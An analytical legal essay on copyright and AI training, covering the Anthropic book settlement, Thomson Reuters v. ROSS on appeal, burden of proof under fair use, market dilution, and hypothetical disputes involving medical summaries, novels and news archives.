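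By April 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3 percent. Unclaimed money goes to the other claimants, but because so few works were unclaimed, Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) predicts only a modest increase in payments, even though the judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6 million. After those fees and the approved expenses and reserves, about $1.38 billion is left, or roughly $3,100 per claimed work before interest.

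Anthropic's settlement payment is not a reliable measure of the going rate for training on a book. The plaintiffs' strongest claim was about downloading the books, and a developer that bought lawful copies would not face that claim. Fortune (2026) made the payment sound like a late license fee by reporting that Anthropic would pay after using pirated copies "to train its Claude chatbot", but Anthropic represented in the settlement that none of its commercially released language models had trained on either pirate library.

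The amount also reflects the penalties Anthropic faced at trial. Copyright law lets owners of registered works claim a fixed sum per work without proving a loss. The $3,000 is about four times the $750 minimum for ordinary infringement. Anthropic would have owed about $362 million at that minimum and about $72 billion at the maximum of $150,000 per book. A developer negotiating an ordinary license for an obscure textbook would not face these damages and would pay according to how useful the textbook was. The settlement instead allots the same amount to every book, regardless of its value for training.

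Anthropic also got less than a licensee would. The settlement releases it only from claims about copying up to August 25, 2025, and not from claims about its models' output. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files, subject to legal duties to preserve evidence, as the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains. A license would normally let the developer keep and use the files. As an estimate of a license fee, $3,000 may therefore be too high because it reflects the risk of penalties, or too low because it includes no future rights. The settlement doesn't show which effect is larger.

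The claims rate is more useful than the price. It shows that the great majority of owners of book copyrights will take money from an AI company when someone contacts them, offers a reasonable sum and gives them a simple form. But they were accepting payment for something that had already happened, and some of them might refuse to license future training.

### One owner or hundreds of thousands

The settlement is also unusually good evidence of the cost of dealing with scattered owners. The administrator sent notices to 594,945 potential class members. There were more potential members than books because an author and a publisher may both have rights in the same book. The administrator gathered contact details from more than 170 publishers, several writers' organizations, the Copyright Office and commercial databases. Its estimated expenses were about $15 million, or $31 per book.

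These are transaction costs, meaning what the parties spend on arranging a deal beyond the price itself. They would be low for the headnotes, because there is only one owner to find and it knows what it owns. Suppose ROSS and Thomson Reuters had been willing to deal and had spent $30,000 on lawyers to agree on a license. That is about $13 for each of the 2,243 headnotes, or about a tenth of a cent each if the same contract covered all 28 million.

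To license the 482,460 books individually, a developer would have to find each book's owners, check who holds the AI rights and get signatures. If this cost $150 per book, the developer would spend about $72 million before paying any owner. If a book were worth $200 to the developer and its owners would accept $100, a license would create $100 of value for the two sides to share, but they wouldn't sign one because arranging it would cost $150. At the settlement's cost of $31 per book, the same license would leave them $69 better off in total.

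However, a developer could not easily arrange licenses for $31 a book without a court. A class action binds owners who do nothing, and owners of only 1,802 works validly opted out before the deadline. An ordinary license requires each owner's consent, so a developer could not license books whose owners didn't respond. The class also included only books with a standard identification number and a timely copyright registration, which made their owners easier to trace. The $31 also excludes the fees of the lawyers who negotiated the settlement, although much of that money paid for the litigation.

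In 2011 a federal court rejected a proposed class-action settlement that would have licensed Google's future use of the books it scanned, in part because the settlement released future claims. The *Bartz* settlement avoided that problem by covering only past conduct, so it did not create a market for training licenses.

Publishers can lower the cost per book by licensing many books at once. If one publisher holds the AI rights to 3,000 titles and a contract costs $30,000 to negotiate, the cost falls to $10 per book, and the license in the example goes ahead. Asking each author first, as HarperCollins did, adds back some of the cost, though the publisher at least knows how to reach them. A market is therefore more likely for a large academic publisher's catalog than for self-published novels or books whose publishers have closed, even if all are equally useful for training.

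On this measure, headnotes are about as easy to license as any text. The main obstacle was that Thomson Reuters did not want to help a rival. An offer to license headnotes to a company outside legal research, with a price and a date, would have been better evidence than any of the news or book deals. A developer sued by thousands of authors should instead collect evidence of its search costs, including how many owners it contacted, how many replied and how much it spent per signed license.

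## Who must prove harm, and when public benefit outweighs it

When neither side has much evidence about a market, the result can depend on which side has the burden of proof. Fair use is an affirmative defense, so the copier must raise and prove it. Once Thomson Reuters had proved infringement, ROSS had to prove that its copying was fair. On the fourth factor, this reverses the usual burden in a lawsuit, because the party accused of causing harm has to show that there was none.

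### Disproving a market that does not exist yet

A defendant accused of taking sales can look for sales figures, but one accused of harming a market that has not opened has to argue about what would have happened, because no figures exist. In a civil case, the defendant only needs to show that its account is probably true, but how hard that is depends on what counts as a potential market.

Suppose the evidence suggests a 30 percent chance that legal publishers would ever license headnotes for AI training. Under the *Texaco* test, which counts markets "likely to be developed", ROSS should win on this issue. If a court counts any market that might develop, ROSS loses on it unless it can show that the chance is close to zero.

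Judge Bibas's 2025 ruling is closer to the second approach. ROSS had argued that Thomson Reuters "has never participated—and never would participate" in a market for training data. The judge held that ROSS had not offered enough evidence to rule out a potential market. JD Supra's *What Thomson Reuters v. Ross Does and Doesn’t Say About Fair Use* describes this as a "willingness to assume" one. Judge Bibas also found, as Skadden notes, that ROSS had not offered enough evidence that it was not developing a substitute for Westlaw.

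The Supreme Court handled a similar gap differently in *Campbell*. 2 Live Crew had offered no evidence about how its parody affected the market for an ordinary rap version of the song, so the Court held that the group could not win summary judgment and sent the case back for the parties to fill the gap. In ROSS, the owner won judgment because of the gap. That can be proper, because a party that would carry the burden at trial loses at summary judgment if it has no evidence to put before a jury. But ROSS could point to the refused license and to Thomson Reuters's statement that it had never tried to sell Westlaw content for training. A jury could reasonably have found for ROSS on the licensing market, so on this narrow point the judge's 2023 decision to leave the question to a jury seems the better one.

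The Scholarly Kitchen's *Copyright's Big Win in the First Decided US Artificial Intelligence Case* (2025) predicted that the burden would become harder for defendants to meet as AI companies and publishers announced more deals. The prediction is probably right for news and books, where a developer must now explain away signed contracts.

### The argument over the burden in June 2026

Dale Cendali, arguing for Thomson Reuters, relied heavily on ROSS's burden of proof. When Judge Restrepo asked for her best evidence of market harm, she first answered that "it's their burden to show that there isn't", according to the Third Circuit's *Transcript from the audio recording of the oral argument* (2026). She then mentioned ROSS's advertising and the customers who had switched.

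Mark Davies, for ROSS, said on rebuttal that Thomson Reuters still needed to "come forward with some evidence" of significant harm. Judge Bove asked him the basis for that, since precedent put the burden on ROSS. Davies conceded that ROSS bore the burden but said the relevant figures were Westlaw's own subscriber numbers, and asked, "How on earth can we do that?" He added that the record contained evidence of customers leaving ROSS to return to Westlaw.

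His complaint is partly right. Before trial, each side can demand the other's records, so ROSS could have asked for subscriber numbers and the reasons customers gave for canceling. But it could not have demanded records of a licensing business that Thomson Reuters had never started.

The Supreme Court suggested a sensible way to divide the burden of proof in *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985). Once an owner shows a reasonable probability that the infringement caused a loss of revenue, the infringer has to show that the loss would have happened anyway. Thomson Reuters could probably meet the first step by pointing to the law firms that switched. ROSS would then have to show that those firms left for the lower price or the monthly contract, so the lack of evidence about their reasons would hurt ROSS. For license fees, Thomson Reuters would first need some evidence of a buyer it would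 have sold to.

Judge Bove agreed that there was an evidentiary burden "once we fix the parameters", but doubted that the burden could determine which markets count. In the September opinion, Montgomery-Reeves cited "undisputed evidence" that ROSS aspired to compete with Westlaw, so Thomson Reuters did not need to rely on the burden of proof to win on substitution. The burden matters more to the finding on training data, because there was much less evidence of that market.

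### UpCodes and standards written into law

Both sides drew on *American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes*, which the Third Circuit had decided on April 7, 2026. The society (ASTM) writes technical standards for materials and products. Building codes often incorporate such standards by reference, so a builder may have to follow a document that a private organization owns. UpCodes posts codes and standards online. The court agreed with a federal judge in Pennsylvania that UpCodes was likely to succeed on fair use, as Law360's *3rd Circuit* (2026) reported.

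The word "likely" reflects the stage of the case. ASTM had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the posting while the lawsuit continued. To decide such a request, a court predicts who will win, often before the parties have finished collecting evidence. ASTM could lose the request and still return with better sales figures, whereas ROSS lost at summary judgment, after years of litigation, and had no similar chance to improve its evidence.

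The two lawyers in ROSS interpreted the decision differently on market harm. Cendali said it made clear that a defendant must establish a lack of market harm. Davies said the decision depended on the evidence rather than the burden of proof, and that it required an owner to give "concrete numbers" instead of anecdotes and advertisements. These readings are compatible, because a defendant can carry its burden by pointing out that an owner with every opportunity to measure its losses has produced no measurement.

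That is roughly what happened in *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org*, a 2023 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington that the UpCodes panel cited. A nonprofit had posted incorporated standards for free for 15 years. The standards organizations had no economic analysis showing that this hurt them, and ASTM's sales had risen. The court thought the fourth factor did not strongly favor either side, and it found fair use.

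The Second Circuit asked less of copyright owners in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), in which four publishers sued a digital library that lent scanned books for free. The publishers offered no sales data of their own, but the court still found market harm because free copies of whole books were an obvious substitute for licensed e-books. Thomson Reuters's position falls between those of ASTM and the publishers. It had testimony that customers had switched, which ASTM lacked in its Washington case, but ROSS's product was a less obvious substitute for headnotes than a scanned novel is for an e-book.

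Davies also said that ROSS's use was even more clearly transformative than the one in *UpCodes*. That comparison has a serious weakness, because a builder has to read the exact words of an incorporated standard to know what the law requires, while a lawyer can read a judicial opinion without the headnote and nobody breaks the law by ignoring a headnote. The comparison would be stronger for headnotes that merely repeat the court's words, but the judgment against ROSS included none.

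### The public benefits ROSS claimed

Courts can also weigh harm to the owner against the copying's benefits to the public. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court included these benefits in the fourth factor. It told courts to compare them with the money the owner would probably lose, and to ask whether they relate to copyright's aim of encouraging new expression.

ROSS told the Third Circuit that its use of headnotes had "radically promoted scientific progress" and increased access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025). At argument, Davies said the founders wanted "to get people access to law", and he praised competition as a benefit in itself. Stevens & Lee report that ROSS also warned that a ruling against it would stifle AI development.

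Cheaper legal research is a public benefit, but part of it comes at the copyright owner's expense. If 1,000 lawyers leave a $200-a-month Westlaw plan for ROSS's $69 plan, they save about $1.6 million a year and Westlaw loses $2.4 million in annual revenue. A court that counted the whole saving as a public benefit would be rewarding ROSS for taking Westlaw's customers. If the 1,000 subscribers are instead legal aid lawyers who previously had no research service, Westlaw loses nothing and the lawyers' clients get better advice. Evidence about lawyers like these would have been the best support for ROSS's claim, but ROSS advertised to people who were choosing between its service and Westlaw.

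ROSS would also have to show that the benefit came from the copying, which is as hard to prove as the cause of Westlaw's lost sales. If ROSS argued that the copying did less harm because it could have built an equally good search engine without the headnotes, it could not fairly claim the whole search engine as a benefit of the copying.

Thomson Reuters argued that the public would lose if everyone could copy. Cendali asked why the company would keep hiring and training people to analyze the law if others could "free ride" on their work. LexisNexis made the same point in its brief. This is a fair answer to a claim about progress, since ROSS itself had found the editors' work useful. But the argument depends on whether Westlaw would lose enough subscribers because of copying for AI training to make headnotes unprofitable.

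In March 2026, ROSS made a national security argument in a letter to the panel about two new court filings by the AI company Anthropic in its dispute with the Defense Department. ROSS wrote that the government "heavily relies on AI models" that need training data, and that finding fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). The government's reliance on AI is some reason to worry about a ruling against all unlicensed training. But it is a weak reason to excuse ROSS, a legal search company that had closed five years earlier, and it does not show that AI developers could not pay for the data they need.

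In September 2026 ROSS drew the court's attention to a statement by the Justice Department. Thomson Reuters answered that the statement did not support ROSS's fair use defense, as Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports. The department's views on fair use do not bind a court, and general support for AI training would not settle whether a company may copy a competitor's editorial work when it could use public judicial opinions instead. Thomson Reuters had already distinguished its case in a November 2025 brief, which suggested that AI training might be fair use in other cases but not in this one, according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*.

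Judge Bibas had once thought a jury should decide whether the public was better served by "protecting a creator or a copier". In 2025 he decided the question himself. He accepted that the public has an interest in access to the law, but reasoned that judicial opinions were already freely available and that the public had no right to Thomson Reuters's analysis of them. He also thought copyright served the public by rewarding people who build good research tools.

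Brinsa recounts that ROSS repeated its arguments about access to law and AI development on appeal, but its defense still failed. The panel declined to treat AI as a special case. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that new technology is "often at the forefront of our copyright cases" and that the court regularly applies established principles to it. The panel also found that ROSS copied for ease, not out of necessity. This weakens the claim of public benefit because it means ROSS could have pursued the same goals lawfully.

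### How much the fourth factor weighs

In the district court each side won two factors, so the result depended on how the judge weighed them. Judge Bibas wrote that "factor two matters less than the others, and factor four matters more" (quoted in Debevoise's *An Early Win for Copyright Owners in AI Cases*, 2025). The *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025), which supported ROSS, argued that the second factor deserved more weight.

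The panel raised the same split in June, when Judge Montgomery-Reeves asked Davies what would happen if the first and fourth factors favored Thomson Reuters. He replied that ROSS would still win because of the second and third, since the test has several factors and *Google v. Oracle* had started with the second. Cendali said she knew of no case in which a defendant had won on fair use that way. She also cited *Harper & Row*, where the Supreme Court called the fourth factor "the single most important element of fair use".

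Market harm was unusually easy to see in *Harper & Row*. *Time* had agreed to pay to publish the first excerpts from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir. After *The Nation* printed an article that quoted from the memoir, *Time* canceled its final payment of $12,500. The copyright owner could point to a specific buyer and sum, which Thomson Reuters could not do for training licenses.

Nine years later, in *Campbell*, the Court left the phrase out. It told courts to weigh all four factors together in light of copyright's purposes, and said the importance of market harm varies with its size and with the strength of the other factors. In *Texaco* that same year, Judge Newman noted the omission and concluded that the Court had apparently stopped treating any factor as the most important. This history supports Sag's criticism that Judge Bibas repeated the older phrase "without qualification". However,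 Judge Bibas's result does not require the fourth factor to outrank the first, only that the two together outweigh the second and third.

In *Warhol*, the Court decided only the first factor, so it did not restore the ranking. But it considered substitution under that factor, asking whether the copier's purpose is so close to the original's that one work might replace the other. Building a rival product can therefore weaken a defendant's fair use defense before a court considers market harm.

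That happened to ROSS on appeal. It had only a slight advantage on the second factor, and the court no longer needed the fourth to break a tie. Even if ROSS had persuaded the judges that the market evidence was evenly balanced, that slight advantage would still have had to outweigh both its similar purpose and its unnecessary copying.

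## Applying the ruling to generative AI

ROSS's lawyer, Mark Davies, began the June argument by telling the Third Circuit that Judge Bibas's fair use ruling put in question "the core technology of the AI revolution". Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote in the September opinion that ROSS's framing made the case appear to be about the future of AI legal technology, but that "appearances can be deceiving". Whether Davies or Montgomery-Reeves was right about the stakes depends on how later courts use the Third Circuit's ruling, which many of them are not bound to follow.

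### Which courts must follow it

The ruling binds federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, as well as later Third Circuit panels, unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. Authors and publishers have brought most of the large generative AI suits in California and New York, which are in the Ninth and Second Circuits. Judges there can adopt the panel's reasoning if it persuades them, but they must follow their own circuit's precedents, which in New York include *Texaco* and *Bill Graham*.

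A copyright owner who wants to rely on the ruling can sometimes sue in a court that has to apply it. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, and an owner can generally sue a corporation in the state where it is incorporated. The company may then ask to move the case to California because its staff and records are there. If the judge agrees, the California court would generally apply the Ninth Circuit's view of copyright law, so the owner would have gained nothing by filing in Delaware.

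Even a Delaware judge would have some freedom in a chatbot case. In an interlocutory appeal, an appeals court generally answers only the questions that the trial judge certified, and Judge Bibas's fair use question covered only ROSS's use of the headnotes, not AI training in general. A Delaware judge would have to accept the panel's statements of law, such as its rule that ease does not justify copying. But the panel's view of ROSS's purpose concerned one search engine, so the judge would need to assess the chatbot's purpose separately.

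### ROSS's request for rehearing

On October 7, 2026, ROSS asked for 21 extra days, until November 3, to petition for rehearing en banc, in which the full appeals court would reconsider the panel's ruling. Thomson Reuters did not oppose the extension, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026). ROSS then filed its petition, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as Law360 reported on November 5. The petition appears to be still pending as of early December.

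Appeals courts rarely grant rehearing by the full court, and they usually look for a conflict with earlier decisions or a question of exceptional importance. ROSS can reasonably argue importance, since it stressed in its October motion that this was the first appellate case on AI training. A conflict is harder to show because no other appeals court has ruled on the subject, although ROSS could argue that the panel departed from *UpCodes* or from the Supreme Court's software cases. A majority of the active judges would have to vote for rehearing. Judge Bibas could not take part, because federal law bars judges from hearing appeals from their own decisions.

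If the court grants rehearing, it would usually vacate the panel's opinion, so trial judges in the circuit would no longer have to follow it. If the court refuses, ROSS can still ask the Supreme Court to take the case. Meanwhile, the dispute over the remaining headnotes would still be pending trial in Delaware, where the judge would have to apply the panel's ruling.

### Whether the result depended on the training-data finding

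Later courts must follow an appeals court's holding but not its dicta, which are remarks unnecessary to the decision. In *In re McDonald* (2000), the Third Circuit described dictum as a statement that a court could delete without seriously damaging the foundations of its holding.

Under that test, the training-data finding looks dispensable. Without it, substitution, ROSS's purpose and the amount it took would still have counted against the company, so ROSS would very likely have lost anyway. Brinsa even explained the panel's conclusion on market harm without mentioning training licenses.

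Copyright owners can answer that when a court rests a decision on two grounds, neither is dictum merely because the other would have been enough, as the Supreme Court said in *Woods v. Interstate Realty* (1949). The analogy helps owners but is imperfect, because *Woods* concerned grounds that could each decide a case, while the lost licenses were one of two harms within one of the four fair use factors. That structure leaves open whether lost licenses alone could defeat fair use.

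A trial judge in the Third Circuit would probably accept that a market for training licenses can count before the copyright owner has sold any, because the panel used that proposition in its analysis. But the panel didn't have to decide how much weight such a market carries by itself. That question may be the main issue in a case about a general chatbot that takes few customers from any particular work, and the judge would be deciding it for the first time.

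Courts outside the Third Circuit have less reason to care whether the finding of a licensing market is a holding or dictum. They would ask whether it is well reasoned, and it is not the most persuasive part of the opinion, because the panel had little evidence of buyers and could have left the finding out.

### Generative and non-generative AI

Montgomery-Reeves wrote that ROSS's product was not generative because it "would not create any new expression". Judge Bibas had similarly cautioned in 2025 that "only non-generative AI is before me today". Sag found the distinction unclear because Bibas did not explain why it mattered.

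A system's ability to write new text could help either side. It gives the developer a better claim to a new purpose, which was the main reason Judge Alsup gave for excusing Anthropic's training. But it also means the system can compete with writers. ROSS's product could take subscribers from Westlaw, but it couldn't write headnotes that competed with Westlaw's own.

The panel also described AI in a way that fits ROSS's system better than a chatbot. In a footnote, Montgomery-Reeves explained machine learning as training on examples of inputs paired with outputs. ROSS's inputs were legal questions and its outputs were graded passages, so the exact wording of a question mattered little. A chatbot first learns by predicting each next word of ordinary text from the words before it, so the author's wording supplies the outputs. A chatbot developer would therefore find it harder to argue, as ROSS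 did, that the wording was interchangeable, but it could more plausibly argue that it needed a huge variety of text.

Before the argument, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, suggested that the judges' treatment of market impact could reveal a lot about the ruling's effect on other AI cases. That seems right, because courts assess market harm under the fourth factor whatever the product does. Mondaq's *AI Training Fair Use and the Burdens of Being First* noted that many of Judge Bibas's findings, including the one on whether ROSS displaced a real or potential market, did not really depend on the kind of AI involved. The results may still differ, since a model with many uses may displace several markets slightly or none at all.

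### Whether any licensing market now defeats fair use

Advocates reacted quickly to the September ruling. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gave the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that helps authors who want their work to circulate widely, thought the court had done "a disservice to fair use". The law firm Baker Botts had predicted in the summer that the decision would significantly affect both AI developers and content owners.

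Generative AI defendants arguably have reason to worry. The panel looked at what the product was for rather than treating training as a purpose of its own, asked whether the developer needed the material, and counted harm caused by a product that displayed none of it. Copyright owners can use each of those steps against a chatbot. The Authors Alliance's complaint about merger, by contrast, matters mainly for short factual statements, because there may be only a few ways to word something like a rule of law. It matters less for novels, which can be written in countless ways.

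Some coverage went much further. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reported that training is not fair use if a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. That is wrong. Later in the article, Mills says more carefully that an emerging market is enough to weigh the fourth factor against the developer. A developer can lose one factor and still win the case, at least in principle.

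A hypothetical example shows how much the broad version would change. A historian scans 4,000 cookbooks to measure how much sugar recipes have called for since 1950, and publishes only the averages. Nobody sells licenses for this, so the historian relies on fair use. Then two publishers begin selling "research scanning" licenses for $5,000 each. Under the broad version, the next historian to do the same work would have no fair use defense, even though the averages don't substitute for any cookbook. The panel did not have to consider such a case because it had found ROSS's purpose very similar to Westlaw's.

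Mills also quotes the panel as finding that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing". According to Mills, the panel noted that Thomson Reuters already trained its own AI on headnotes, and reasoned that the absence of licenses to others did not disprove a market. The article calls for some caution because it also says the Third Circuit affirmed *Bartz*, a California case that settled and that the Third Circuit had no power to review. If the quotation is accurate, copyright owners can argue that a market may count while it is still forming, and developers can respond that the finding concerned headnotes, so an owner of crossword puzzles or knitting patterns has to show that developers want those too.

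The popular claim is accurate only in a fairly narrow sense. In the Third Circuit, a developer whose use resembles the owner's can no longer win the fourth factor just by showing that nobody has sold a training license yet. Tech Policy Press' *Thomson Reuters v Ross Provides Insight* had already suggested after the 2025 ruling that recognizing value in training data could make things harder for generative AI, which is a safer prediction than an automatic rule against developers.

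### Market dilution

Many novelists and musicians fear that AI will flood their markets with cheap new work, which doesn't quite match either harm in ROSS. Judge Chhabria called this kind of harm "market dilution" in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the 2025 case that thirteen authors brought over Meta's Llama models.

Chhabria considered three kinds of harm. The first was that Llama might reproduce the authors' books, but it gave no more than 50 words from any of them, even with prompts designed to extract text. The second was lost license fees, which he excluded. The third was dilution. A model trained on books can help people quickly produce enormous numbers of competing books, and readers who buy those will buy fewer written by people, even if the AI-assisted books don't copy a sentence, character or plot.

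He thought this argument would often defeat fair use, even if the training itself was highly transformative. But he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had barely raised the argument and had offered no meaningful evidence for it. He also expected the effect to vary between authors. He wrote that AI novels would probably do little to Agatha Christie's sales but might keep an unknown writer from being noticed.

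Judge Alsup had rejected a similar argument in *Bartz* two days earlier, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works. Chhabria thought the comparison ignored scale, since a teacher can't give millions of people a tool that writes a book in an afternoon. The Copyright Office had also supported the dilution theory in its May 2025 report, though it acknowledged that this was uncharted territory.

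Dilution differs from the harms credited in ROSS in who stops paying the owner, and so in the evidence an owner needs.

| Harm | Who stops paying the owner | Useful evidence | Credited in ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Customers who switch to the developer's product | Cancellations, with dates and reasons | Yes |
| Lost training licenses | Developers who train for free | Signed licenses, offers and requests | Yes |
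| Market dilution | Readers who buy AI-assisted works, whoever made them | Sales by genre, and tests of what the copying added | No |

The panel did not decide whether dilution counts, but an author could cite its ruling to show that harmful output need not contain the copied work. Developers often argue that if the output copies nothing, any sales it takes are lawful competition and a court should ignore them. ROSS made essentially that argument, and the panel still credited harm to Westlaw from a search engine that showed users no headnotes.

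The developer would reply that ROSS built one product to replace another. A chatbot company doesn't direct its customers to write romance novels, and most customers don't. This real difference may be enough to distinguish the cases for a court that reads the ruling mainly as one about direct competitors.

Causation is also much harder to prove. Suppose human-written romance novels would earn $100 million in a year without AI, and AI-assisted novels cut that to $80 million. A model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books might have cut it to $86 million anyway. The unlicensed copying would account for only $6 million of the $20 million loss. A copyright owner who points only to falling sales would also be counting losses from AI competition in general, which copyright does not forbid.

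One author's share of even that $6 million would be tiny, because removing a single novel from the training data would hardly change the model. The dilution argument therefore depends heavily on the rule in *Campbell* that courts consider what the effect would be if everyone copied in the same way.

### A medical reference publisher against a rival

Suppose a publisher called Calder pays doctors to write 15,000 short summaries of the evidence on different treatments. It sells hospitals access for $300 per doctor per year. A start-up called Medley trains a model on the summaries without permission and sells the same hospitals an assistant for $120. The assistant writes its own answers to doctors' questions and never displays Calder's text. Calder sues in New Jersey, so the judge must follow ROSS.

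Calder probably wins the first factor. Medley would point out that its product is generative, and it might argue that an answer written for one patient has a different purpose from a general summary. But a doctor uses either product to find out which treatment works, and the panel considered that kind of practical purpose, not just the training step.

Calder can also identify its customers. If 40 hospitals with 200 doctors each cancel, it loses $2.4 million a year. It should ask those hospitals why they left, because some will have left for the lower price and would have switched to any decent $120 product. Medley's advertisements may help show that it was targeting Calder's subscribers, as ROSS's did.

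Whether Medley needed to use Calder's summaries is a little harder to decide than the similar question in ROSS. Medical journals often hold copyright in the articles that report clinical trials, so Medley has no free source comparable to the judicial opinions available to ROSS. But nobody owns the results of a trial, and Medley could have paid doctors to read the articles and describe the findings in their own words, as Calder did. If Medley used Calder's summaries because that was quicker, the ruling in ROSS weighs heavily against it.

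Medley's better defense may be that copyright doesn't protect parts of the summaries. There are few ways to write that adults should take 500 milligrams twice a day, so the merger doctrine could exclude a sentence like that from protection. Calder can cite ROSS to defend summaries in which its doctors chose which findings to mention and how to explain them, but its claim to a bare dosage table would be weaker.

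Calder could win without a training-data market. If it had licensed the summaries to a hospital billing software company, that license would show that the material had value for AI. But if Calder had refused to license them to Medley, it would face the same difficulty as Thomson Reuters, and its lawyers would do better to focus on the canceled subscriptions.

### Novelists against a general chatbot

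In the next example, 600 novelists sue the maker of a general chatbot in a San Francisco court. The company bought a copy of each novel before training on it, so the novelists have no claim about pirate libraries. ROSS is only persuasive authority in that court.

The chatbot drafts emails, explains tax forms and writes computer code. According to Mondaq's *Ross AI Decision Gives Early Indication of Strengths and Weaknesses*, an article on the 2025 ruling, many AI models serve a clearly different purpose from their training material. That description fits most of what this chatbot does. But suppose users ask for fiction in 2 percent of its 400 million weekly conversations, or 8 million conversations a week. A judge could consider the chatbot a general tool based on the percentage, or a very large producer of fiction based on the total.

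The panel compared the ultimate purpose of ROSS's product with that of Westlaw. Because ROSS's product had only one purpose, the panel's method does not settle which judge is right. The novelists would ask the court to consider story-writing separately. The company would reply that it trained one model for all of these uses and that the court should judge the training as a whole. The company has the stronger argument under current decisions in California, since both Alsup and Chhabria thought that such training was highly transformative.

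If the judge agrees with those judges, evidence that publishers sell training licenses will probably not help the novelists much. Their substitution argument is also weak unless the chatbot can produce passages from particular novels or close imitations of them. Baker Botts' *Out of the Shadow Library* notes that some generative AI suits challenge only the training, some challenge the output and many challenge both. The novelists would be wise to test the output before deciding how to plead their case.

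That leaves dilution as their best theory. They would need sales figures for different genres before and after the chatbot appeared, and a test of how much worse its fiction would be without unlicensed books. A fall in sales of formulaic thrillers, whose readers care less who the author is, would be stronger evidence than a general decline in publishing.

Parts of the ruling still help the novelists. Novels are far more creative than headnotes, so the nature of the work, a factor that slightly favored ROSS, should favor the novelists. They can also cite the panel's approach to the amount taken and demand that the company explain why it needed recent novels. The company has a better answer than ROSS did, because most novels that are free of copyright in the United States due to their age came out before 1931. A chatbot trained on no later fiction would have missed almost a century of changes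 in how people write and speak.

The company would rely on *ROSS* too, stressing that the case involved a direct competitor. The company never marketed itself as an alternative to novels or set its prices to compete with bookshops. It would probably win unless the novelists bring better evidence than the authors did in *Kadrey*.

### A news archive that sells training licenses

The last hypothetical copyright owner is a newspaper with an archive of 3 million articles. Four developers each pay it $2 million a year to train on the archive. A fifth developer copies the articles without asking, and the newspaper sues in Delaware.

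Unlike Thomson Reuters, this newspaper has several unrelated buyers who agreed on a price before the dispute. Patterson Belknap, a law firm, predicted after the 2025 ruling that plaintiffs in generative AI cases would rely on the ruling's licensing finding. It argued that these markets are no longer merely "potential", citing Reuters' October 2024 deal to license its news content to Meta. Thomson Reuters owns Reuters, so it licensed other content to an AI developer despite having refused ROSS. This is consistent with the idea that it refused ROSS because ROSS was a rival.

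The newspaper's possible loss is also easy to estimate. If the fifth developer is allowed to copy for free, the other four have less reason to renew, and $8 million a year is at risk. Some of that pays for service. If $500,000 of each contract is for clean files and daily updates, the developers may keep paying for those, and the newspaper stands to lose $6 million a year.

Whether a court counts the $6 million may depend on what the fifth developer built. Suppose it sells an assistant that tells people what happened in yesterday's news. Readers might cancel their subscriptions, and the assistant's purpose is close to the newspaper's. The newspaper could then claim both harms credited in ROSS, with much better evidence of the licensing market. It would have a strong case, even though the nature of the work may slightly favor the developer because news articles are largely factual.

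Now suppose the developer used the same articles to train software that reads warehouse orders. The developer needed examples of ordinary English, and nobody will cancel a newspaper subscription because of the software. Under *Bill Graham*, a sufficiently new purpose would keep the lost license fee from counting as market harm, even though four other developers pay it. But *Bill Graham* does not bind a Delaware judge, and the ROSS panel did not need to decide whether to follow it on this point. The newspaper would argue that the Third Circuit has recognized a market for training licenses and that a market for licensing its articles already exists. The developer would respond that the Third Circuit recognized such a market only in a case against a company whose purpose was almost the same as the copyright owner's.

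The developer's argument seems slightly better, because otherwise an owner could narrow fair use by finding a few customers willing to pay. But the newspaper has a good reply on whether the developer needed to copy the archive. Four competitors bought it, so the developer could have asked the price, or it could have trained on ordinary English from out-of-copyright books or government reports. If the developer copied the archive only because that was faster, a judge following ROSS would count that against it when considering the amount taken.

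An owner in this position may also have claims that do not depend on market harm. On October 19, 2026, Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic, alleging that it scraped their websites in breach of the sites' terms and bypassed technical protections, according to Mills. A court can decide whether a developer bypassed technical protections without valuing a training license.
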